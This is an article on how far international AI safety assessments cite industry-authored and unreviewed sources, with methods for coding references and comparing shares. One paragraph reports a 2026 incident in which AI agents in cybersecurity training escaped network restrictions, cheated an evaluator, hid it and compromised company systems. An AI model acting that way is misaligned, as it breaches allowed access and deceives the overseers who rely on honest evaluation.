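# How far international AI safety assessments rely on industry-authored and non-peer-reviewed sources

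## The assessments and the kinds of sources they cite

International AI safety assessments summarise for governments the existing research on what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they may cause and what can reduce that harm. The main ones are the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit in the United Kingdom, and the reports of a scientific panel that the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025. These assessments contain little or no original testing and draw on work published by others. A good part of that work comes from the companies that build the systems, or has not gone through peer review, in which outside experts examine a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.

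In its *Preliminary Report*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) acknowledges its dependence on AI companies, writing that they largely design the safety evaluations of their own models and that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share. How much a government can learn from an assessment therefore depends partly on who wrote its sources and who checked them.

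### The International AI Safety Report

The report's mandate comes from the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI (models that can perform a wide variety of tasks). The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work. According to a UK government notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

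A yearly report soon proved too slow, so in October 2025 the team issued the first of two shorter "Key Updates". According to the foreword to *First Key Update* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the field can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks. The first update covered advances in capabilities and their implications for several critical risks. The second covered technical safeguards and risk management, and is dated 25 November in *Second key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

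The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before a summit in New Delhi. According to a summary by the British research institute BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it has 220 pages and 1,451 references. The first edition, from 2025, also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The writers limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel. That choice probably affects the reference list too, because a few developers hold most of the information about their own frontier models.

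### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and their mandate is to synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report has 386 numbered references and covers a much wider range of subjects than the *International AI Safety Report*, including health, education, agriculture, labour markets, human rights and children's use of chatbots. The panel says its next annual report will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

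The two assessments are not independent of each other. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, also sit on the panel. The panel's reference list includes the 2026 safety report twice, as a website and as a preprint, and the panel cites it when discussing how developers choose what test data to share. When the same conclusion appears in both assessments, readers therefore cannot assume that two groups reached it separately.

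On 21 September 2026 the panel followed up with an "advance unedited version" of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief covers an incident between May and July 2026 in which AI agents undergoing cybersecurity training and evaluation at OpenAI got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the non-profit evaluator METR, and wider research. It released the brief about two months after the events, which is less time than many journals take to review a paper. An assessment produced this quickly has little choice but to use what the companies and a few outside investigators publish.

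### How a source gets in

More than 30 people, most of them at universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations, write the *International AI Safety Report* and choose its sources. People tend to cite the literature they know, which sometimes includes their own work. For example, Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, belongs to the writing group and is first author of a preprint in the reference list.

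Outside specialists on each subject read the early drafts. Bengio and colleagues then send a consolidated draft to the senior advisers, civil society organisations, companies, and an Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of that panel, according to a summary on Bengio's website by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The countries include China but not the United States, where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are based.

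The 2026 edition lists 18 industry reviewers. They include the AI developers Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, IBM, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI, as well as other firms such as the consultancy Deloitte. Several of these companies reviewed a text that cites their own documents. Five of the first seven entries in the reference list come from Anthropic, Cohere, LG, Google and OpenAI, though these entries describe particular models and so are hardly typical of the whole list. A company's reviewer can usefully correct a misreading of its test results, but can also press for a more favorable description of them.

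None of the reviewers has a veto. The writers, chapter leads, lead writers and chair consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate", and the writing team jointly had full discretion over the content. Under the drafting principles in the UK notice, the report should acknowledge where experts disagree and why, and it can record dissenting views. The companies supply many of the documents and comment on the draft, but the writers decide which documents to cite and how far to trust them.

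The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went through a shorter process. The panel's members wrote it in three months, over one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, with drafting support from United Nations University staff. Wider consultation with external experts follows publication. The panel also claims full discretion over content and describes the text as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse point by point. In the press release for its September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel adds that its findings do not need UN review or approval. Its secretariat names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, none of which is an AI developer.

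### Kinds of source

The 2026 safety report's list holds almost every kind of document that people write about AI. Seven kinds matter most here.

A system card is a developer's own account of a model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it applied, usually published on the day of release. The second entry in the list, Anthropic's "System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5" (2025), is an example. A model card, such as Google's for Gemini 3 Pro, is similar and often shorter. The card is the first public evidence on many questions about a new model, such as whether the model helped testers with a dangerous task or behaved differently when it detected a test, and sometimes it is the only evidence for a while.

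Companies also announce results in blog posts. OpenAI's "Learning to Reason with LLMs" (2024), which introduced the company's first reasoning model, is in the list as a web page. Such a post may contain real measurements, but it is also a product announcement, and the company decides how long and detailed it is.

A technical report is longer and closer in form to a scientific paper. It typically describes how a team built a system and how the system scored on standard tests. The "Qwen3 Technical Report" (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an example.

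Preprints are research papers posted publicly before, or without, peer review. Most computer science preprints are on arXiv, a free online archive whose moderators check submissions for subject and basic scholarly form but not for whether the results are right. The list includes "Vision Language Models Are Biased" (2025), by An Vo and colleagues, as a preprint, along with papers from bioRxiv and PsyArXiv, the corresponding archives for biology and psychology.

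Conference papers are minor publications in most sciences, but in computer science they are often the main ones, and the leading conferences reject most submissions. Sunnie Kim and colleagues presented "Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models" at the 2025 CHI conference, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Journal articles go through a similar but slower review. The list includes one by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2025), on how using generative AI without guardrails can harm the learning of high-school mathematics.

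The seventh kind is the report by a non-profit evaluator, an organisation that tests AI models without selling them. METR's "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (2025) is the best-known example. It measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can finish, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The UN panel took one of its headline statements from this line of work, that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

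These labels overlap because some describe a format, some a place of publication and some an author. The Qwen3 report is a technical report, a company document and an arXiv preprint. METR's report is also on arXiv. Product pages, consultancy surveys, books, government papers and online databases fall outside the seven kinds, as do the news stories, draft laws and US Senate testimony on the UN panel's list.

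### Peer review and authorship

In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to other researchers in the field, usually two to four, and usually without revealing the reviewers' names to the authors. The reviewers report on whether the method can answer the question, whether the data support the conclusions, and whether the authors have missed earlier work or an obvious alternative explanation. At a journal, the authors then revise the paper, sometimes over several rounds and many months, until the editor accepts or rejects it. The big AI conferences use a single cycle with a fixed deadline, in which the authors get one chance to reply to the reviews before a committee decides. In both cases, the reviewers work mainly from the manuscript and whatever data and code come with it, and they seldom rerun the experiments.

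The *International AI Safety Report* goes through a process that resembles peer review, with far more reviewers than any journal would use. But no outside editor can reject it, and its writers weigh the criticism themselves. A government department published the report, and its authors also posted it as a preprint. When the UN panel cites it, the panel is citing a source that no journal or conference has accepted.

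Who wrote a source does not determine whether it has been peer reviewed. The most visible company documents, system cards and announcements, do not go through review, and academics have strong career reasons to seek it, but the reference list contains many exceptions to this pattern. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs produced the paper on AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, and *Nature* published it in 2024 after peer review. METR, which has no model to sell, published "How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?" as a blog post in July 2025, without review by a journal or conference. Vo and colleagues' preprint and Anthropic's system card are also unreviewed, though a reader would have different reasons for caution with each. The asterisks in the 2026 list mark references classed as industry-affiliated and do not show whether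 they were peer reviewed.

A work's review status, unlike its authorship, can also change after it first appears. Shayne Longpre and colleagues posted an audit of the licences on AI training datasets as a preprint in 2023 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. The 2026 safety report cites both versions as separate entries. METR's study of long tasks appeared as a blog post in March 2025, then as a report on arXiv, and then as a paper in the proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The safety report cites the arXiv version. The UN panel cites the blog post as reference 6 and the conference paper as reference 11, so its list includes the same measurements as both an unreviewed and a reviewed source.

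## Sorting sources by who wrote them and whether they were reviewed

To measure how far an assessment relies on company or unreviewed sources, researchers first code the sources, which means putting each one into categories under written rules. They need to record company authorship and peer review in separate columns. The wording of the rules affects the totals considerably, because many AI papers have authors at both universities and companies, and many exist as both a preprint and a reviewed paper.

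### Four tests for company authorship

A coder can classify a source by who published it, where most of its authors work, whether any of them works for a company, or who paid for the research.

The publisher test is the quickest, because the answer is usually in the reference itself. It suits system cards, model cards and product announcements, which often name no individual authors. It fails on company research that appears in an outside venue. For example, *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google model that plans robots' actions from images and text. It lists 22 authors, and 21 give Google as an affiliation, while the other, Marc Toussaint, gives only TU Berlin. But the paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), so it is not an industry paper under the publisher test.

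Citation style can also change how a source is sorted. Bengio and colleagues list Google DeepMind as the publisher of "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" (2023), although the entry links to arXiv. If they had cited it as an arXiv preprint, as they do with hundreds of other papers, the entry would not list a company as publisher.

A coder applying a majority test has to open each paper because the 2026 reference list shows at most 18 names per entry and no employers. Under this test, PaLM-E is an industry paper, with 95% company authors. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that answers scientific questions by searching the literature, is not an industry paper. It lists 25 authors: four at Meta, 13 at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and the rest at universities. Three of the four Meta authors also list the University of Washington. Counting each of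 these three as half a company author lowers the company share from 16% to 10%. That doesn't change the classification here, but it could for a paper close to 50%.

Under an any-author test, both PaLM-E and OpenScholar are industry papers. Studies of whole conferences often use this test because software can apply it easily. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) uses it and reports that since 2018 industry-affiliated papers at five AI conferences have documented their methods more fully than academic papers. Because a paper with one company author and a dozen academic ones counts as industry-affiliated, the result does not directly apply to papers with only company authors.

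The share of papers counted as industry-authored depends heavily on whether all authors must be from industry or only one. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, sorted arXiv's AI preprints by their authors' institutions. For 2025 they counted 18,335 academic preprints, 2,594 from industry alone, 7,441 with both academic and industry authors, and 16,462 that they could not classify. Among the preprints they could classify, 9% had only industry affiliations and 35% had at least one. A test requiring a majority of industry authors would give a figure between the two. The unclassified preprints, 37% of the total, could change any of these figures.

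A funder test classifies papers by the funders named in their acknowledgements instead of by their author lists. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, extracted 78,333 funders' names from Scopus, a database of academic publications. They reviewed the more frequent names by hand, classed a funder as industry if it was neither public nor non-profit, and used software to match the rarer names against the resulting list. By this test, companies funded 10% of the papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas note that their figures are lower than those of studies based on affiliations. This is probably partly because companies seldom list themselves as funders of their own employees' research, so a funder test can miss a paper like PaLM-E.

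*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) measured industry ties in several ways across 295 social media articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 8% had an author employed in the industry, and 20% had some tie that a reader could identify from the article itself, including its funding statement. The figure rose to 49% when the researchers searched public records for funding, collaboration or employment within the three to five years that journals ask authors to declare. Even this may be low, because public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding listed on the CVs of the journals' academic editors. But many of these ties are much weaker than authorship. For example, having written a paper with a Meta employee three years earlier counts. The 49% is therefore useful for estimating how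 many articles had an author with a connection to disclose, but it is a poor guide to who wrote them.

For an assessment's reference list, the most practical choice is to combine the publisher and majority tests and to record the other two separately. The combination covers both anonymous company documents and company papers in outside venues, and it comes close to the definition that Bengio and colleagues use themselves. A second person can repeat it by following these steps:

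1. Before starting, draw up a list of for-profit AI companies, including their research labs and subsidiaries.
2. Open the version of the source that the assessment cites, and copy each author's affiliations as printed.
3. Code the source as industry-authored if a company on the list published it as its own document, or if more than half of the authors name such a company. Add authors from different companies together. An author with two affiliations counts as a company author if either is on the list.
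4. Note in separate columns whether any author names a company, and which funders the acknowledgements mention.
5. If the source gives no affiliations, try the authors' email addresses, as Maganur and Kejriwal did in a second pass. If that fails, write "unknown".

The company list has to be settled before sorting begins because people disagree about individual organisations. Gnewuch and Ruas, for example, describe OpenAI as a non-profit research organisation. OpenAI began as one, but it sells access to its models, and Bengio and colleagues treat its documents as industry sources. Two coders who settled such cases as they went along could differ on dozens of entries.

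The majority rule can understate industry involvement. A paper with 45% company authors counts as non-industry even if the company supplied the model, the data and the lead author. The any-author column shows how many such papers there are, and therefore how high the industry share could be under a looser definition.

### What the asterisk marks

The *International AI Safety Report* marks some of its references with an asterisk as industry-affiliated, which could save a coder much of this work if the marking were reliable. The definition, given in a note at the head of the 2026 references, is nearly the same as the rule above: papers "either published by a for-profit AI company" or with "more than half of the authors" at such a company.

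In the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, the asterisk meant that a source was a report from a for-profit AI company or that "at least 50% of the authors on ..." worked for one. According to the note, the marking relied on the affiliations given in the publications and "should not be considered exhaustive". Read literally, the 2025 author test applied only to preprints, so a company paper in a journal would get no asterisk. The 2026 wording drops the restriction to preprints and the caveat, and raises the threshold from at least half to more than half.

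Under the 2026 wording, PaLM-E and three other well-known papers should have an asterisk, but none of them does. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs produced the AlphaFold 3 paper in *Nature*. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, has eight authors, six of whom list Google as their affiliation. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, appeared at a conference on fairness and accountability.

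They all appeared in reviewed venues. A fresh hand count of entries 1 to 280 in the 2026 list, taking each venue as printed, gives 92 asterisks. All 92 belong to preprints, company reports or web pages, and none to an entry that cites a journal or conference proceedings. The clearest evidence is the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which is listed twice. The preprint (entry 167) has an asterisk, but the *Nature* version (entry 270) does not. Similarly, a 2022 Anthropic preprint on training a helpful and harmless assistant (entry 64) has an asterisk, while the conference paper by Ganguli and colleagues, which shares at least 14 of its authors, does not. The writers probably changed the wording of the rule between editions but kept applying it as before.

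Some sources also have an asterisk by mistake. OpenScholar has one, although only four of its 25 authors list a company. Whoever placed it may have mistaken the Allen Institute for AI for a company, since the institute's 13 authors and Meta's four make up 68% of the team. But OLMo 2, a language model from the same institute, has no asterisk. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), a preprint on reproducing the abilities of OpenAI's o1 model, has an asterisk, although its authors come from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, New York University and two research institutes, none of them an AI company. *Octo* (2024), a preprint on a model for controlling robots, also has one, but it comes from three American universities and Google DeepMind, so a company majority is unlikely. The 2025 edition also has an asterisk on a document from the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit.

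The exact threshold matters for *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Five of its ten authors work at companies (two at Google DeepMind and one each at Microsoft, Hugging Face and Anthropic) and five at universities. The 2026 rule requires "more than half", so the asterisk in the 2026 list is wrong. It would be right under the 2025 rule, which a share of exactly 50% satisfies.

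The list consistently omits the asterisk from company papers in reviewed venues. At least ten of the first 280 entries have this error. They include the four papers above, the *Nature* version of R1, OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions (entry 63), Google's papers on chain-of-thought prompting (71) and a speech-recognition model called Conformer (49), and two Google papers on medical diagnosis in *Nature* (118 and 119). Wrongly placed asterisks follow less of a pattern. Three cases are clear and one is probable, though a check of all 92 asterisked entries might find more. Correcting both kinds of error would raise the industry share of these 280 entries only from 33% to about 35%.

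Relying on the asterisks distorts a comparison of company authorship with peer review much more. Someone who took an asterisk to mark an industry source would find that none of the 92 industry sources had been peer reviewed, and might conclude that companies avoid peer review. That result would come entirely from how the writers placed the asterisks. In practice, an asterisk means something like "company document or company preprint", though a few academic preprints were also marked by mistake.

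The tests give different answers for the same five sources:

| Source | Company is the publisher | Most authors at companies | Any author at a company | Asterisk in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | No individual authors in the entry | No individual authors in the entry | Yes |
| PaLM-E, by Driess and colleagues | No | Yes, 21 of 22 | Yes | No |
| Evaluation science, by Weidinger and colleagues | No | No, 5 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
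| OpenScholar, by Asai and colleagues | No | No, 4 of 25 | Yes | Yes |
| *O1 Replication Journey* | No | No | No | Yes |

### Review status as cited and today

Review status needs two columns, because a preprint can later become a reviewed paper. The first records whether the version cited in the assessment was reviewed. It counts as reviewed if the citation names a journal or the main proceedings of a conference, and as not reviewed if the citation names arXiv, bioRxiv, a company or a website. The second column records whether any version had passed review by the date of the coder's search, along with that date and the venue.

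The two columns differ for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that developers use to test their models. Bengio and colleagues cite it as a 2023 preprint, but New York University's archive lists the Proceedings of COLM, the Conference on Language Modeling, as its publisher. GPQA is therefore unreviewed as cited but reviewed today. COLM first met in October 2024, more than a year before the 2026 assessment came out, so Bengio and colleagues could have cited the reviewed version. Readers who see "arXiv" in the entry might wrongly suppose that no outside expert had examined the test.

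The 2026 list has both versions of a study on whether developers will run out of human-written text to train on. Entry 206 is a preprint dated 2022. Entry 267 is the conference paper, *Position: Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which forecasts that training datasets will match the available stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Entry 206 therefore counts as unreviewed as cited but reviewed today, while entry 267 counts as reviewed in both columns.

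However, the date on entry 206 is misleading. Its title matches that of the 2024 paper apart from the word "Position", and arXiv keeps every version of a preprint at one address, so a reader who follows the link will probably see the revised text. If an older version has different data or conclusions, the paper's later acceptance does not show that the older version passed review, and the coder should note which version supports the statement in the assessment.

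Searching for a preprint's exact title can miss later versions, because authors often change titles during review. "DeepSeek-R1: Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning" became "DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning" when it was published in *Nature*. A second search for the first few authors and a distinctive word from the title catches most such changes. Comparing editions also helps. The 2025 edition cites "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words", which adapted transformers to images, as a 2021 conference paper, while the 2026 edition cites the arXiv version. Anyone comparing the two lists as cited would count this as a move towards unreviewed sources, though the paper had passed review years before either edition.

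The as-cited column better measures what an assessment presents to its readers. The other column is fairer to the research itself and should be the basis for any claim that a body of evidence has never had outside review.

### Hard cases

Some sources don't fit clearly into "reviewed" or "unreviewed", and a coder should decide how to treat them before starting. Näther, Herzinger and colleagues (2024) did this for a literature review in *Migrating Software Systems Towards Post-Quantum Cryptography*. They listed the types of less formal literature they would accept, such as preprints, white papers, government documents, theses and workshop papers, and those they would exclude, such as blog posts, podcasts and webinars. They also excluded older versions of studies they had already included. Someone coding an assessment's sources can also list every type in advance, but must include blog posts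 because the aim is to count them.

Workshop papers come from small meetings held alongside a big conference. Organisers usually have them reviewed, but more lightly than main conference papers, and often accept unfinished work. "Broken Neural Scaling Laws" (2022), for example, comes from a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS. A hasty coder might mistake it for a main conference paper because the conference's name appears in the entry. The safest treatment is to count workshop papers as unreviewed but label them, so that anyone who disagrees can move them and recalculate.

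Books are similar. Academic publishers commonly send a proposal or manuscript to outside readers, but practice varies and the finished book seldom shows what review took place. A textbook such as *Deep Learning* (MIT Press, 2016) therefore counts as unreviewed, under its own label. This classification does not reflect its quality, and few readers would trust it less than a typical conference paper. Some apparent book chapters are conference papers, because publishers issue many proceedings as books. Entry 121, on an AI tutoring system, is in Springer's *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*, a series made up largely of proceedings, so the coder has to check whether that volume is one.

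Reports by governments and international bodies, such as the UK AI Safety Institute's account of how it tests models or the OECD's papers on AI, are neither industry-authored nor peer-reviewed. Many have had internal checks or expert comment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose 1999 report on aviation is also in the list, runs an especially thorough expert review. But the organisation that publishes such a report also manages its review, and no outside editor can reject the text, as is also the case with the *International AI Safety Report* itself.

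News stories are also unreviewed, and their publishers are companies but not AI companies. Entry 209 is a Reuters story about Meta's plan to spend up to $65 billion in a year. The figure came from Meta's chief executive, but the story is not industry-authored because Reuters wrote it, and this coding records only authorship. A news story can also look like a journal article. Entry 76, on AI models that solved mathematics problems at the level of top students, is listed with *Nature* as the source and a volume and page number, but it is a piece by one of the journal's reporters. The identifier in its link begins with "d41586", while those for *Nature*'s research papers in the list begin with "s41586".

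METR and Epoch AI (a research institute that tracks trends in AI) are non-profits, so their reports count as non-industry. Most of the cited versions have not been peer reviewed, including METR's blog posts and Epoch's online databases. These organisations sometimes depend on developers for early access to models or for paid work. The coder should record this dependence in the funding column or in a note, without changing the authorship code.

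Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on two reports by the consultancy McKinsey, one about how companies use AI and a 2020 report about making semiconductors. McKinsey advises companies on AI and has an AI division, so the asterisk on the first report is defensible. The asterisk on the semiconductor report applies the phrase "for-profit AI company" quite loosely. A separate label for other companies avoids this problem. It limits the industry count to firms that develop or sell AI systems, and still shows readers that a business with something to sell wrote the report.

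### The four cells

With these rules, almost every entry in a reference list fits into one of four cells. The examples come from the 2026 list, with review status as cited:

| | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-authored | PaLM-E, by Driess and colleagues; AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*; "Attention Is All You Need"; DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card; Gemini 3 Pro model card; DeepSeek-R1 preprint |
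| Not industry-authored | Bastani and colleagues on high-school mathematics; the conference paper by Villalobos and colleagues | *GPQA*; OpenScholar, by Asai and colleagues; METR's blog posts; government reports; news |

Entries with unknown affiliations stay outside the table, and anyone counting sources should report how many there are. If the coder uses a source's current review status instead of its status when cited, GPQA moves from the unreviewed column to the reviewed column, as do preprints whose reviewed versions are also in the list, such as DeepSeek-R1 and entry 206. A paper moves the other way only if a journal or conference retracts it.

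### Checking that two coders agree

The usual way to test whether the rules are clear enough is to have two people code the same entries independently. Näther and colleagues did this with a random sample of roughly 10% of their search results, then discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. For the 1,451 references in the 2026 list, 10% would be about 145 entries. The coders should calculate their agreement before the discussion, because reaching a consensus removes any disagreement.

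The simplest measure is the percentage of entries on which they agree. It can flatter them, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for that:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreements, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance if each coder assigned categories at random but used each one as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

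Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, each sort 50 entries into industry and non-industry, with these invented results:

| | Ben: industry | Ben: not industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: industry | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Ana: not industry | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 18 | 32 | 50 |

They agree on 15 + 27 = 42 entries, so p<sub>o</sub> is 42/50, or 0.84. Ana chose "industry" for 40% of the entries and Ben for 36%. By chance they would both choose it for 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.144 of the entries, and both choose "not industry" for 0.60 × 0.64 = 0.384. Adding these gives p<sub>e</sub> = 0.528. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528), or about 0.66. Values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement under a common rule of thumb, though the cut-offs are arbitrary.

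Kappa depends on how common each category is. If Ana and Ben had both chosen "industry" for only two entries and both chosen "not industry" for 40, with the same eight disagreements, they would still agree on 84% of the entries. But p<sub>e</sub> would rise to 0.788 and kappa would fall to about 0.25. Most of their agreement would be on easy "not industry" cases, and they would disagree on eight of the ten entries that at least one of them called "industry". It is therefore best to publish the full table along with kappa.

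A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of kappa. With a kappa of 0.66, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.45 to 0.88 for 50 entries, and from 0.53 to 0.79 for 145 entries with the same pattern of answers. The kappa formula also works for the four cells together, with four categories instead of two, and a separate kappa for each axis shows whether coders disagree more about authorship or review status. The individual disagreements are often more useful than the kappa. If most of Ana's extra industry papers had only one company author, she was probably applying the any-author test, and the coders can fix that by rewording the rule and trying it on a new sample.

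A language model can serve as one of the coders. Maganur and Kejriwal gave three models the affiliations from 100 papers and checked the answers by hand. GPT-4o-mini got 87 right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86. Newer models would probably do better, but some errors come from the data. In one of the study's examples, the affiliation text included "Computer Science Engineering", and the model listed this as a university. High agreement between coders, whether people or models, shows only that they applied the rules in the same way. For example, two coders who both relied on the asterisk would wrongly agree that PaLM-E is not an industry paper.

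## Comparing the shares with other literature

Whether an assessment draws a large share of its references from AI companies depends on how much of the relevant literature those companies write. If a third of the references come from companies, and companies write a third of the literature, the share is about what random selection would produce. If companies write only a tenth of the literature, the share is roughly three times what random selection would produce.

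An assessment may have a high industry share because companies produce most of the evidence on a question, so its writers have to cite them. Or the writers could have used other sources but picked company ones more often, perhaps because they knew them better or found them sooner. Writers can correct this bias by searching more widely, but they can do little about a lack of independent evidence, which changes only if someone pays for independent tests or companies give outsiders more access. A high share of preprints can have either cause too, since a field that publishes quickly will have many of them whatever its readers prefer.

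### The representation ratio

The representation ratio compares what writers cited with what they could have cited:

representation ratio = share of the reference list ÷ share of the eligible literature

The eligible literature is everything the writers could reasonably have used. A ratio of 1 means a type of source is as common in the assessment as in that literature. A ratio of 2 means it is twice as common, and 0.5 means it is half as common.

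The reference list is easy to define, but the eligible literature isn't. Take an invented assessment with 1,000 references, of which 300 are industry-authored. All the numbers below are illustrative:

| Eligible literature | Industry share of it | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers of the past five years | 10% | 30 ÷ 10 = 3.0 |
| Papers on the risks of general-purpose AI | 20% | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 |
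| Papers, system cards and reports on the newest models | 50% | 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 |

Depending on the baseline, an assessment with the same 300 references could be said to over-represent companies threefold or to under-represent them. The broad baseline includes thousands of papers that no writer on AI risk would consider, such as those on crop imaging. The narrow baseline leaves out research on jobs or education, which an assessment may also cover.

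An assessment's mix of topics can produce a high ratio even if its writers have no preference for industry sources. Suppose an assessment takes 60% of its references from research on frontier models, where companies write 45% of the literature, and 40% from research on social effects, where they write 5%. If it cites companies at those same rates within each topic, the industry share of its references is 0.60 × 45% + 0.40 × 5% = 29%. If frontier models make up 10% of the whole literature and social effects the other 90%, the industry share of the literature is 0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 5% = 9%. The overall ratio is then 3.2, although the ratio within each topic is 1. The cause is the assessment's scope, which its sponsors or writers chose before anyone picked a source. This could easily happen with the 2026 safety report, whose writers limited it to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

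Calculating a ratio for each chapter or topic is therefore better. A ratio well above 1 within a narrow topic suggests that the writers favoured company papers, although they may have had good reasons, such as those papers' larger experiments or newer models. A ratio of 1 does not show that an assessment is free of company influence, because if companies write 80% of the literature on a question, a proportional reference list still depends on them for 80% of its sources.

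Both shares also need the same coding rules, dates and document types. Most literature databases contain only papers, so they omit much of what companies publish, such as the system cards and blog posts that appear in reference lists. Comparing a reference list with such a database therefore makes the ratio for industry too high.

In their study of company-funded papers, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues use nearly the same calculation, which they call the Citation Preference Ratio. They divide the citations a group of papers receives from other AI papers by the number it would receive if citations were proportional to its share of papers. The ratio for industry-funded papers rose above 1 in 2021, meaning that AI researchers had begun to cite them disproportionately often.

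Researchers at the German university FAU have made this comparison for climate change, examining the sources of every statement on climate policy in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) since 1990. According to FAU's *Climate-economic models overrepresented in policy assessments* (2025), integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine the economy and the climate, are cited at least ten times as often as their share of the climate-policy literature would predict. In the summaries for policymakers, the factor is 20. This may be partly because the models are useful to governments, which want to know what different emission paths would cost. But usefulness does not obviously explain why the factor doubles between the full reports and the summaries. Anyone measuring an AI assessment could likewise calculate one ratio for the full text and another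 for the sources behind its executive summary.

### Industry's share of AI research

The broadest baseline for company authorship is Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI. It counted about 258,000 English-language AI publications in computer science for 2024, using OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. Of those with known affiliations, 68.1% came from academia, 12.4% from government institutions, 11.5% from industry and 4.6% from non-profits. The industry share was about twice as high in the United States, at roughly 24%, which matters for assessments that mainly discuss American models.

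After correcting misplaced and missing asterisks, about 35% of the first 280 entries in the 2026 safety report's list are industry sources, roughly three times the 11.5% baseline. In Maganur and Kejriwal's arXiv figures, 9% of preprints have only industry affiliations and 35% have at least one, which puts the ratio between about 1 and 4. None of these ratios shows selection in favour of industry sources, because both baselines cover AI research of every kind and exclude system cards.

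Research on AI safety would be a closer match. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks emerging technology, puts that literature at about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most. ETO found the articles with a machine-learning model, using a deliberately broad definition of safety, and warns that the model sometimes picks up unrelated work. The data end before the release of most models that the 2026 safety report discusses.

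The article does not give an industry share for this literature, but a coder could estimate one by applying the majority rule to a random sample of 400 of the articles. The margin of error would be at most about five percentage points. Adding the system cards and technical reports that companies published in the same years would bring this baseline closer to the range of sources available to an assessment's writers.

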